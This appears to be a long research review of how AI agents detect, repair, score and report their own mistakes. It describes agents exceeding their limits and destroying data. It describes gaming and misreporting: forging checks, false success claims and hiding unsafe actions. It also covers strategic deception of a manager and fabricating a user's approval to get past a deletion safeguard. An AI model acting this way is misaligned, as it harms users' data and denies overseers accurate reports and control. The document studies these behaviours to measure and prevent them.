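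Some errors can't be fixed once they are made. Dokme and colleagues checked 30 runs state by state to see when a fix stopped being possible. In nine runs they could identify the exact moment, and it was always the mistaken action itself. In 14 others, the error was still fixable at the end of the run. Better recovery skills wouldn't help in those nine runs, so the agent has to avoid the action. Deleted records were especially hard to restore, even when a fix existed. In one set of everyday app tasks, agents with a repair plan restored them in 2 of 60 attempts.

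Other errors become harder to repair before anyone can see them. In the failed command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the last point at which recovery seemed possible, and about 16 for the first visible sign of trouble. The cutoff for recovery means only that the agent made no successful repair afterwards, so a better agent might have had longer. The table agent's run fits this pattern, with a wrong rename at step 9 and no visible failure until step 20.

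Giving agents more steps helps only up to a point. In the *CodeTracer* runs, Li and colleagues found that raising the limit from 10 to 40 steps increased Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 12.7% to 38.0%. Raising it to 100 added only 3.7 points, and further steps added nothing. Agents that had committed early to a wrong idea often used the extra steps for repeated searches and edits.

*ParaRecover* scores agents separately on diagnosing an error and on replanning after it. The agent has to work out which of its parallel calls went wrong and which later calls those errors affect, then revise its plan. A language model assigns most of the scores, which range from 0 to 100. On the easier level, GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 for diagnosis but 41.2 for replanning. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall average, scored 78.9 and 55.2.

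Nevertheless, every model completed at least 88% of the tasks. The replanning score penalises unnecessary changes and extra rounds of calls, so a low score often means that an agent reached the goal inefficiently. The tools were also simulated. Redundant calls were the hardest errors to diagnose. DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 69.3 on these and 84.3 on wrong parameter values. Redundant calls usually produce no error message, so this result, like the desktop results, suggests that agents repair visible errors more easily.

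An agent's recovery rate can also depend on whether its training included examples of recovery. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recoveries, and the share of restarts from its own failures in which it recovered rose from 0.35% to 10.3%. Training on a similar amount of text from clean, successful runs improved its success from a clean start but left its recovery rate at 0.35%.

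### Does one recovery help with the next?

Duan and colleagues also examined whether repairing one error prepares an agent for later ones. They paired each repaired error with every error that began later in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents repaired 76.0% of the later errors when they were the same type as the repaired one and 47.5% when the types differed. Duan and colleagues conclude that recovering from an error helps an agent with similar errors.

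The evidence for this is weak because it includes no comparison with agents that had failed to repair an earlier error of the same type. Misplaced clicks, for example, are easy to repeat and easy to fix, so pairs of them would have a high repair rate even if the agent had learned nothing. Runs with many errors also count heavily, since ten repaired errors in one run produce 45 pairs. Across all pairs, agents repaired 56.8% of the later errors, only slightly more than the 51.7% they repaired across the whole dataset.

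The evidence on speed has a similar weakness. In 79.4% of same-type pairs where agents repaired both errors, the later repair took no more steps than the earlier one. But this figure includes ties, which are likely when most repairs take only a few steps. If half the pairs were ties and the later repair was faster in half of the rest, the figure would be 75% without any learning.

Researchers could test the effect directly by restarting an agent many times from the same later error, sometimes with the earlier mistake and its repair in the history and sometimes with an equally long stretch of ordinary work. The environment would have to be identical in both conditions. If the agent repaired the later error more often when the history included the earlier recovery, that would show it had learned something from that recovery.

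## How should recovery be scored?

Suppose that at step 21 the table agent restores the name `customers`, finishes the task at step 40 and tells the user that everything went smoothly. The agent noticed and repaired its error and completed the task, but the scheduled job had already recorded that the company had no customers, and the final message was misleading. A test could score this run as a success or a failure, depending on which of these outcomes it measures.

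| Quantity | What the test counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Runs in which the agent acknowledges the error | Whether the agent repairs it, and repairs made without comment |
| Local recovery | Errors that the agent removes | Whether the agent finishes the task |
| Task recovery | Runs completed despite a mistake | Errors left in place, and how much the recovery contributed |
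| Steps to recovery | Steps between an error and its repair | Errors that the agent never repairs |
| Side effects | Unwanted changes that remain at the end | Damage outside the files and records the test compares |
| Disclosure | Runs in which the agent tells the user about the error | Whether the agent repaired the damage |

The number of steps an agent takes to recover can be misleading because it can be measured only for errors the agent repairs. An agent that repaired only its easiest errors would look fast. In ReInBench, Duan and colleagues found a median of two steps for all three desktop models, although the share of errors the models repaired ranged from 46% to 66%. Scoring the share of all errors repaired within, say, five steps avoids this problem because unrepaired errors count against the agent.

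Side effects need a separate measure because they can come from steps that look correct. More than half of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found were in steps that annotators had labelled correct.

### Rescues and harms

A developer might give the harness a recovery operation, such as undoing the last action or reading the screen again. The success rate after the operation is a poor measure of its value, because some of those runs would have succeeded without it. Agents in ReInBench repaired more than half of their desktop errors without help, so an operation that did nothing could still appear to repair more than half. The rate also doesn't show whether the operation caused some runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

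Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, solve this with a paired design. They stop a run at some point and continue it twice from exactly the same state, once with the recovery operation and once without. Let $Y_i^0$ be 1 if task $i$ succeeds without the operation and 0 if it fails, and let $Y_i^m$ be the result with the operation. A rescue turns a failure into a success, and a harm does the reverse:

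$$R_i = \mathbf{1}[Y_i^0=0,\ Y_i^m=1], \qquad H_i = \mathbf{1}[Y_i^0=1,\ Y_i^m=0]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The effect on one task is $Y_i^m - Y_i^0 = R_i - H_i$, so the average effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate. Very different operations can have the same average effect, as in this invented example with 100 pairs of runs:

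| Result | Operation A | Operation B |
|---|---|---|
| Success either way | 70 | 53 |
| Rescue | 3 | 20 |
| Harm | 0 | 17 |
| Failure either way | 27 | 10 |
| Total successes without the operation | 70 | 70 |
| Total successes with the operation | 73 | 73 |

A developer could reasonably use operation A in every run. Operation B changes the result of 37 runs, and almost half of the changes are for the worse. The gain from B is also much less certain, with a standard error of 6.1 points against 1.7 for A, because every rescue and harm adds to the variation between pairs. But B has more potential, because a rule that used it only in the runs it helps would gain 20 points instead of 3.

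Chance can produce rescues and harms too. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on every run and the operation does nothing, 100 pairs will contain about 21 apparent rescues and 21 apparent harms. Xiao and colleagues avoid most of this by having the model always choose its most likely next word. If an agent samples its actions at random, a test needs several continuations with the operation and several without it. The test should also compare the unassisted continuations with one another to show how many differences arise by chance.

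### The ALFWorld experiment

Xiao and colleagues tested the design on ALFWorld's household tasks, with Qwen3-14B as the agent. A quarter of the way through each run, they altered what the agent saw. In the main condition, they replaced the current observation with the one from two actions earlier. The recovery operation, called a refresh, ran an extra "look" command and showed the agent the result.

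In 106 tasks, refreshing immediately after an outdated observation rescued 17 and harmed 10, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 16.0). When the observation was correct, refreshing rescued 2 and harmed 6, a net loss of 3.8 points (−9.4 to 0.9). The two effects differed by 10.4 points, with an interval that just reached zero. On another 100 tasks, they differed by 4.0 points (−5 to 14). Refreshing therefore seems to help more when the observation is outdated, but how much more is uncertain.

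The effect of timing was less clear. Among the 93 tasks that the agent could solve when left alone, the advantage of refreshing after an outdated observation rather than a correct one was 14.0 points with no delay, and 18.3, 15.1 and 14.0 points after delays of one, two and four actions. The interval for the no-delay figure runs from 2 to 25 points, so the best time to refresh remains unclear.

In one control for the refresh, the harness carried out the "look" command but hid the result from the agent. After a delay of four actions, this version still gained 10.4 points, compared with 13.4 for the full refresh, and it rescued eight of the same ten tasks, so most of the rescued runs didn't need the new information. The interruption alone may have made the agent abandon a bad course, which would also explain why it sometimes abandoned a good one.

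### A router that decides when to refresh

Xiao and colleagues used the paired results to train a router, a small program that decides during a run whether to refresh. It estimates the probability that the observation is faulty, the probability $p_0$ of success if the agent continues, and the probability $p_1$ of success after a refresh. It then calculates

$$u = (1-p_0)\,p_1 - \lambda\,p_0\,(1-p_1)$$

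The first term is high when the agent is likely to fail without help and succeed with it, and the second is high when the agent is likely to succeed without help and fail with it. With $\lambda = 1$, $u$ is $p_1 - p_0$. The researchers set $\lambda = 2$, so a possible harm counts twice as much as a possible rescue. If a refresh would raise the chance of success from 50% to 60%, $u$ is $0.3 - 2 \times 0.2 = -0.1$, and the router does nothing. If it would raise the chance from 40% to 70%, $u$ is 0.18, and the router refreshes if it also rates a faulty observation as likely enough.

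The test ran 75 new tasks under four conditions, for a total of 300 episodes. Success rose from 70.33% with no refreshes to 73.33% with the router, a gain of 3.00 points (95% interval 0.67 to 5.67). The router rescued 11 episodes and harmed 2. Most of the gain came when observations were two actions out of date, where success rose from 60.0% to 69.3%. The router never intervened when the observation was correct.

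A simpler rule that refreshed about as often, but checked only whether the observation looked faulty, gained 2.00 points from 6 rescues and no harms. The router gained 1.00 point more, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.67 to 2.67, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting the outcome of a refresh works better than detecting a fault. The router's overall gain also depends on three quarters of the episodes having a faulty observation. If only 5% did, it would gain about 0.2 points.

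### Applying the design to an agent's own mistakes

The altered observations are environmental faults, which an agent can correct by looking again. The table agent, however, could look at the database again and still believe it had renamed the right table. A test that applied the paired design to policy-induced errors would branch from states just after the agent's own mistakes. At step 10, some copies of the table agent would continue unaided, while others would receive, for example, an instruction to check which table the live application uses. The test would also need branches from correct runs, because a recovery operation will sometimes interrupt an agent that has made no mistake.

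Shen and colleagues have done part of this with coding agents. Their measure of a history's value gives the agent's chance of success if it continues without help, and they compared this with its chance if it started again with the remaining steps. In each of 30 failed runs, they picked the earliest point at which starting again looked clearly better, which was step 7 on average. In 240 actual restarts with the remaining steps, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. They made these estimates only for failed runs, so they couldn't count the successful runs that a restart would have spoiled.

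*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restarted simulated robots from states saved during failed runs. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained a saved state from which the robot had at least an even chance of success by continuing. The number rose to 33 when the robot used a scripted manoeuvre that released the object and pulled the arm back. But for a deliberately weakened version of the same robot model, the manoeuvre reduced the number from 50 of 51 failures to 43. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the available operation as well as on the state.

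The branches could also record harm. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, has a template for branching from a recorded run and replacing the agent's next action with another, such as a request for approval. It classifies the outcome as a safe completion, an unsafe completion, a correct refusal or an excessive refusal. Without such categories, an operation that finished the table task by deleting the backups would count as a rescue.

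### Should the harness intervene or wait?

Intervening after every error would interrupt many agents that were about to fix the error themselves. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, which predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it without help. ReCoF takes the goal and up to five recent steps as input, then combines predictions from a language model and from classifiers trained on past errors.

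The predictions were scored with Macro-F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false positives and gives repaired and unrepaired errors equal weight. ReCoF scored 73.5% for errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (against 68.8% for the best competing method), 74.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (against 72.9%) and 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 (against 61.7%). The lead for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to mean much, since that part of the test had only 63 errors. ReCoF identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agents failed to repair, so a harness that relied on it to decide when to help would miss many of these errors.

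Duan and colleagues also gave ReCoF the step that contained the error, which it wouldn't have in use. They ran no interventions, so the results don't show whether acting on the predictions would help. An agent may be unable to repair an error because nobody can repair it. Waiting can also do harm even if a repair is likely, since the table agent might restore the right name only after the scheduled job has run.

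Intervening when a model predicts failure can make agents perform worse, even if the model predicts well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict failure and used it to trigger either a warning or the reversal of the agent's last action. Given one failed and one successful example, the model rated the failed one as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. Yet on questions that require several searches, every version of the intervention lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, by at least 25 percentage points.

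If $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ is the share of failures that become successes and $d$ is the share of successes that become failures, the change in the success rate is

$$pr - (1-p)d$$

Intervention therefore helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating these rates on about 50 tasks before using an intervention widely. In one such pilot on ALFWorld, $r$ was 12% and $d$ was 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. Because the agent failed 89% of the time, they expected a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best simple intervention raised success by 2.8 points.

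Vasudev and colleagues compared separate runs of each task from the start, so these rates do not isolate rescue and harm as the paired design does. If an agent had an 11% chance of solving each task, it would fail 89% of the tasks it had solved when it ran them a second time, even if nobody intervened. The formula would still correctly give a net effect of zero, but $d$ would look like severe harm.

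Failure predictions also don't measure how much an intervention would help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs and, from the same states, tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and giving up. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%. They then trained a controller on the results of these actions. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, the controller handed over less often than a rule based on failure risk (35% of runs against 48%) but succeeded more often (45% against 37%).

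When failures are rare, even a few false alarms can cancel the benefit of detecting them. In one of the robot tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, 13.7% of runs failed. A monitor detected 88% of these failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. The team assumed that resetting the robot is ten times as burdensome as a typical successful run. Stopping at each alarm would then be worthwhile only if the monitor interrupted no more than 1.0% of successful runs, but it interrupted 7.25%.

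### Can a model find the first mistake?

Many of these scores depend on finding the mistake first, which language models still do poorly. The best scores Rahman and colleagues recorded on TRAVERSE were 26.8% for software runs, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3% for command-line runs, by GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 7.2% of the mistakes in software runs.

GPT-5.5, one of the judges, picked a step within three steps of the labelled mistake in 49% of software runs and 54% of command-line runs. The judges did better on short runs. On science tasks, where faulty runs averaged about 12 steps, GPT-5.5 found the first mistake in 63% of them.

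Results are similar on Who&When, an older collection of failures by groups of agents. In *CatchBench* (2026), the best of eleven judges found the decisive mistake in 45.2% of 126 runs, which averaged about nine steps. *DeFA* (2026), a method that makes several model calls per run, reached 52.7% on Who&When overall but only 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps.

Newer judges are more consistent, but they can still be wrong about where an agent made its mistake. Shen and colleagues asked each judge to read the same 20 coding runs three times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times for 19 of them, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5. But in only 3 of its 47 answers on failed runs did GPT-6 Astra name the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. Restarting the agent wherever GPT-6 Astra placed the mistake would have lowered expected success by 7 points, partly because the judge also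 found mistakes in most successful runs.

Training can improve a judge. Rahman and colleagues built Scout from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They first had Gemini 3 Flash explain the human labels for about 1,900 runs and trained Scout to produce similar explanations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Scout's own judgments. For a run with a mistake, the reward was

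$$0.7\,R_cR_i + 0.3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{Scout says the run contains a mistake}]$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct and $R_i$ is the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. Multiplying the two matters because most steps are correct. A judge that labelled every step correct would score 0.5 if the reward averaged the two shares, but it scores 0 with the product.

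Rahman and colleagues report that Scout identified first mistakes more accurately than the frontier judges, both on 258 runs kept out of its training and on science tasks, a field it had not trained on. Part of its advantage may come from learning how these annotators apply their definition of a mistake.

Scout was also useful for choosing among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, it reached 78.0%, compared with 77.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, a difference of three tasks. Choosing a good attempt doesn't require finding the exact mistake in a bad one, so these results are only indirect evidence about Scout's ability to locate errors.

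### How judge errors distort a recovery rate

A judge that wrongly finds mistakes in clean runs can greatly inflate the recovery rate. On the software runs in TRAVERSE, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of runs with a mistake, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of those without one. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake in 200 of 1,000 runs and completes the task in 60 of those, a true recovery rate of 30%. It also completes all 800 clean runs. At those rates, the judge would flag 164 of the runs with a mistake, about 49 of which are recoveries. It would also flag about 440 clean runs, which would all count as recoveries because the agent completed the task. The measured recovery rate would be 81%.

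A more cautious judge doesn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of clean software runs, but it missed two thirds of the runs with a mistake. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the measured recovery rate in the same example would be 78%.

Misjudging where a mistake occurred distorts the count of steps to recovery. On faulty software runs, GPT-5.5 misplaced the mistake by 6.9 steps on average, while the median repair on desktop tasks took two steps, so the measurement error could easily be larger than the count itself.

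Starting every run from a mistake that people have verified removes these two problems, but a judge may still have to decide whether the agent repaired it. If the judge recognises a share $a$ of real repairs and correctly rejects a share $b$ of failed ones, a true recovery rate of $r$ will appear as

$$m = ra + (1-r)(1-b)$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a true rate of 30% appears as 34%, which may be tolerable, but a true rate of 5% appears as 14%. Differences between agents also shrink, so rates of 30% and 60% appear as 34% and 58%. If people check a sample of the judge's decisions, researchers can estimate $a$ and $b$ and recover the true rate:

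$$r = \frac{m-(1-b)}{a+b-1}$$

The sample should include runs from every agent in the comparison, because a judge may recognise one agent's repairs more easily than another's. For errors like the wrong rename, a program can check the repair by inspecting the database, and a judge is needed only for questions such as whether the agent told the user what had happened.

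## What harm do agents do after something has gone wrong, and do they report it?

An agent can do serious harm while repairing a mistake and finishing its task. After the login test fails at step 20, the table agent might restore the right name, find the disk nearly full, delete last month's backups to make room, and report that the rename is complete. Or it might find an administrator's password in an unrelated file and use it to fix the damage faster. In both cases the tests pass and the run counts as a recovery. A safety test therefore has to record what the agent destroyed, whether it exceeded its authority, and what it told the user.

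### What should an agent do after a mistake?

A reasonable standard has five parts, shown here for the table agent.

1. Stop the work that depends on the mistake. The agent edits no more queries until it knows which table it renamed.
2. Preserve the evidence, including logs, backups and the record of its own commands, even if the disk is nearly full.
3. Tell the user what it did, what the effects are, and what it doesn't yet know.
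4. Repair what it has the authority to repair. Restoring the table's name reverses its own action, but correcting the scheduled job's record of customer numbers may be someone else's decision.
5. Hand over the rest, with enough detail for a person to finish the job.

The order can change. If the scheduled job is due to run in a minute, the agent should restore the name first and explain afterwards.

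The leading developers ask for most of this, though in general terms. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) treats mistakes in execution as a distinct source of risk. It asks models to limit the impact of such mistakes by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and keeping users informed. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimization and honesty. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be honest about what it did and didn't do, including its mistakes, and to take special care before destructive actions.

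An agent accused of a mistake may not have made one, so it needs more than a readiness to admit fault. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after someone falsely accuses them of an error. In some of its tasks, the agent receives a second, stronger false accusation however it answered the first, and any changes it has made stay in place. An agent trained to apologise and start repairing at once could do badly on such tasks, so the fourth step has to begin with checking the evidence.

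### Ordinary faults and unsafe workarounds

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file, and put an ordinary obstacle in the way. They used seven faults:

- a missing file
- a missing software component
- a file the agent had no permission to read
- a protected file that needed administrator rights
- a web page that did not exist
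- a page that lacked the requested details
- a website that refused requests because it had received too many

Each fault had a twin, the same task without the fault. Nobody attacked the agents or asked them for anything harmful.

In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a fault (64.9%), the agent did at least one thing that the graders rated medium or high in severity. Some agents searched unrelated private files, while others used administrator rights without asking or switched off security checks on a web connection. In 406 successful runs without a fault, the graders found only one behaviour that serious.

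One agent had to analyse a dataset from a website that kept refusing its requests. It tried several ways around the refusals and came across the site owner's résumé, which contained an email address. It then used the test's simulated email tool to ask the owner for the data, and kept searching the owner's other pages until its time ran out.

Agents disclosed only 51% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final reports. Some of the undisclosed ones were plans or failed attempts, but agents also left out 41% of those they had carried out successfully. With GPT-5 as the model, agents reported 86% of these behaviours under Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, but 54% under another harness, Magentic-One. Yet Codex also accounted for 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims that GPT-5 agents made, so an agent can disclose most of its unsafe actions and still mislead the user about the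 result.

Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of thinking effort and found that more reasoning did not reduce unsafe behaviour, which occurred at every level. In a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, the overall rate was similar, at 53 of 80 runs, but the agents left only 32% of the unsafe behaviours out of their reports. The number of unsafe behaviours rose from 39 to 52 when the harness included an instruction to keep going until the agent reached its goal.

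The 64.9% covers very different kinds of conduct, so it is not the share of runs in which an agent destroyed something. Advising a user to loosen a file's permissions and searching extensively for another copy of a missing page can both count as medium severity. The rate also depends on the mix of faults, and more than half of the faulty runs with GPT-5 in the main experiment involved the missing web page.

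The faults were also not the agents' own mistakes, so this is only indirect evidence about error states. An agent that has just used administrator rights without permission is in an error state, and the affected runs contained two unsafe behaviours on average. But as with wrong steps in general, the first may not have led to the second, since the same fault may have prompted both.

### Repeating an action that may have worked

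Some faults easily lead to mistakes. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the server returns an error that doesn't show whether the payment went through. Trying again could pay the bill twice, and doing nothing could leave it unpaid, so the agent should check the account before doing either.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) introduces BACKDROP, a test with 618 tasks in simulated everyday apps. It includes a fault in which the agent receives the same error message whether or not its action took effect. Across 16 models, agents mishandled this fault in at most 49.7% of runs, mostly by repeating the action without checking. The figure is an upper limit because the graders couldn't always see what had happened. About 41% of the mishandled runs produced a duplicate, such as a second payment, which is roughly one in five of all runs with the fault.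 In another 51% of the mishandled runs, the app prevented harm by rejecting the repeated request.

The strongest models completed about as many tasks with the fault as without it. GPT-6 Astra completed 90.8% without the fault and 91.0% with it, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% and 96.2%. But GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 92.5% to 79.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 92.4% to 76.7%. We can't tell from these scores how often an agent checked before retrying, because a careless retry can still succeed if the app refuses duplicates.

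BACKDROP also compares what agents claim with what they did. Even without a planted fault, an average of 81% of failed runs across the models ended with a message claiming success. When the fault was present, the share of all runs in which an agent overstated its results rose from 27.4% to 39.8%. Many of these agents may have believed what they wrote, which is a different problem from lying, but the consequences for the user are the same.

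Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a much lower rate of false claims than BACKDROP, but the two results are compatible because the gap comes largely from what each figure counts. In training tasks that several Claude models shared, Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of runs, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In BACKDROP, Fable 5.1 claimed success in 62% of its failures on tasks without planted problems, but it failed only 3.4% of those tasks, so these false claims made up about 2% of its runs on them. Anthropic's classifier also flags only clear-cut contradictions, while Lia and Dipta count every mistaken claim of success.

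### Destructive actions in ordinary runs

Rahman and colleagues audited the runs in the TRAVERSE corpus for unsafe actions, including runs that counted as solved. Nobody had planted a fault to provoke the agents. The audit found 65 unsafe actions, most of which seriously damaged files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent never acknowledged a risk.

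One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find, destroying the only copy of a long-running experiment and weeks of computation. Each step looked sensible on its own, and the run counted as solved. Another agent shut down the process that was recording its own session. In some runs, particularly on open-ended science tasks, agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a check that appeared to pass.

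Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, which affect at most 2.6% of the 2,518 runs. The true number is uncertain because the two models that judged the actions disagreed more about safety than about anything else. It is also hard to tell how complete the count is, because Rahman and colleagues picked the candidates for judging with a keyword search and found that a simple pattern search misses 77% of the unsafe actions. The audit covered every run, so the 65 actions describe harm in long tasks generally, not only harm after a mistake.

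Rare cases in real use can reveal more about motive than the totals. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a run in which a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation from the user approving it. The deletion would have freed computing power that the user's experiment needed. Anthropic says such attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

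An agent may recognise that an action is wrong and still take it. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. Analyses of the model's internal activity suggested that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

### Two deleted databases

Two well-known incidents show why an agent's first error, its conduct afterwards and its later report of what happened need separate scores. The facts in the table come mainly from *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), which summarises accounts by the people involved.

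| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A founder was building an application and had declared a code freeze | An agent's credentials did not work during a task on a test system |
| First error | The agent deleted the application's live database | The agent took an access token from an unrelated file |
| Conduct afterwards | It told the founder that a rollback was impossible | It used the token to delete the storage volume with the live database and its backups |
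| Later account | It admitted breaking the freeze when the founder questioned it | It confessed, according to the founder |
| How the data came back | Through the platform's own rollback | From the provider's separate backups |

In the Replit incident, the agent's claim about the rollback could have made the loss permanent if the founder had believed it and given up. The public record doesn't show whether the agent was deceiving him or was mistaken. A test should score such a claim as harmful either way and treat intent as a separate question.

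The PocketOS run resembles the runs that Jha and colleagues describe. It began with an ordinary fault when the agent's credentials didn't work, which was a reason to stop and ask. The agent instead looked for other credentials and found a token with far more power than the task required. It had already exceeded its authority before it deleted the volume.

Both agents eventually admitted fault, but admitting fault when questioned is weaker evidence of honesty than disclosing it unprompted. By then the user already knows that something terrible has happened, and a model can write a convincing explanation from the same log everyone else reads. Its stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it acted. A better measure is whether the agent reports the damage before anyone asks.

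### Do damage reports match the damage?

Kaya and colleagues tested this by letting agents work on a simulated shop's databases and giving them a tool for reporting at the end. The tasks invited mistakes without mentioning them. One asked for a count of cancelled orders during a freeze, and another asked the agent to reduce disk use immediately. The study ran 9,468 trials with six open-weight models, all small enough to run locally.

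At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report, usually because the agent had run out of turns (17% of damaging trials). Of the reports the agents wrote, at least 4% missed or denied the change. Both figures are lower limits because the automatic scorer accepted some misleading reports. Disclosure was still better than in *Agent Meltdowns*, possibly because the agents here had a reporting tool and fewer actions to report. *Agent Meltdowns* used much weaker models, so the comparison shows little about which agents are more honest.

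The 17% shows that an agent that waits until the end of a task to disclose a mistake may never reach it, particularly if repairing the damage uses up its remaining steps. The table agent should therefore report the wrong rename when it discovers it at step 21, rather than waiting until it finishes at step 40.

The same study contains a small-scale version of the PocketOS incident. Kaya and colleagues gave some agents restricted accounts and hid a superuser's credentials, which allow any action, in an application table. Agents used them in 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6%), a rate that is low partly because most agents never saw the credentials. Qwen3.5-9B used them in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw them (29%), mostly after the database had refused a change that its own account could not make.

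The amount of damage is also a poor guide to how an agent behaved, because much of it depends on the system the agent is working in. Permanent loss of protected records ranged from none of 432 trials with the database system Cassandra to 15% with MySQL and SQLite. By default, Cassandra saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. The test setup had cleared a log that might have helped recover records on MySQL, so real losses there could be lower. An agent that deletes a table without checking has behaved equally badly whether or not a snapshot exists, so a test should record both the action and the lasting loss.

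### Tests that begin after misbehaviour

Ordinary tests can show how an agent reacts to its own misbehaviour only if it happens to misbehave. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an early and influential experiment that got round this by making misbehaviour tempting. GPT-4 managed investments for a simulated company that was doing badly, and it received a tip about a merger that it knew it was not allowed to trade on. It often traded on the tip anyway, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it often denied it.

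Because the model made the improper trade itself, its later report is on-policy evidence of how it accounts for its own conduct. But only runs with an improper trade provide this evidence, so a model that almost never makes the trade leaves too few cases to study. Studies of recovery have the same problem when a model rarely errs.

Another approach is to give the model a run in which the wrong step has already happened. *RogueHandoff*, a test in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), gives an agent an unsafe run already under way and tells it only to continue, without criticising the earlier steps or signalling an error. Testers can also request the same harmful act directly, without the history. If an agent refuses the direct request but continues the unfinished run, the history has weakened its resistance.

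An agent can do more than continue or refuse. It might stop and disclose what happened, repair the damage silently and report an ordinary success, or stop the harmful work but leave the damage in place. If the table agent quietly restored the right name, a test that only checked whether it continued would count this as good behaviour, although nobody would know to look for the false customer count. The test should therefore score the next action, the repair and the report separately.

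The instruction to continue is a problem because an agent could read it as approval of everything done so far. Testers could measure how much this matters by changing the wording, or by having a new user take over who plainly hasn't read the log. The earlier steps also usually come from a script or another model, and Wang and colleagues found that models can sometimes tell that the steps aren't their own.

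The UK AI Security Institute placed models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). The research would affect the tested model itself in some scenarios and a different model in others. The institute found no confirmed sabotage. This is reassuring about how the models begin such work, but because the tests started from clean states, it doesn't show what the models would do if the history contained sabotage they appeared to have started.

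A test can also start from real misbehaviour. In an investigation of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic examined a run where Claude Mythos 5 had taken offensive actions on the real internet during an exercise. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the model wasn't in a simulation. With the edited transcript, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

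### Do staged scenarios exaggerate the problem?

Researchers who study harm choose situations where it is likely, and some search for harmful cases. Anthropic explored many simulated workplaces and published cases in which agents altered records or hid a code change, as examples developers can use to build measurements and safeguards. Because these cases were chosen for being concerning, they can prove that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

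The 64.9% rate of unsafe behaviour in *Agent Meltdowns* is for tasks that involved a fault. If 5% of an agent's tasks involved a similar fault, and the agent reacted as it did in the study, about 3% of its tasks would contain unsafe behaviour. Jha and colleagues call their findings a lower bound because they tried only a few faults, one at a time. That is a good argument that other kinds of unsafe behaviour exist, but it doesn't make 64.9% a lower bound on how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

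An agent may also act differently because it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked to. Staged results could therefore look better than reality if the agent behaves more carefully during a test, or worse if it takes risks because it thinks nothing is real. The Mythos 5 incident, in which the model mistook a real network for a simulation, suggests that such risk-taking also threatens real systems.

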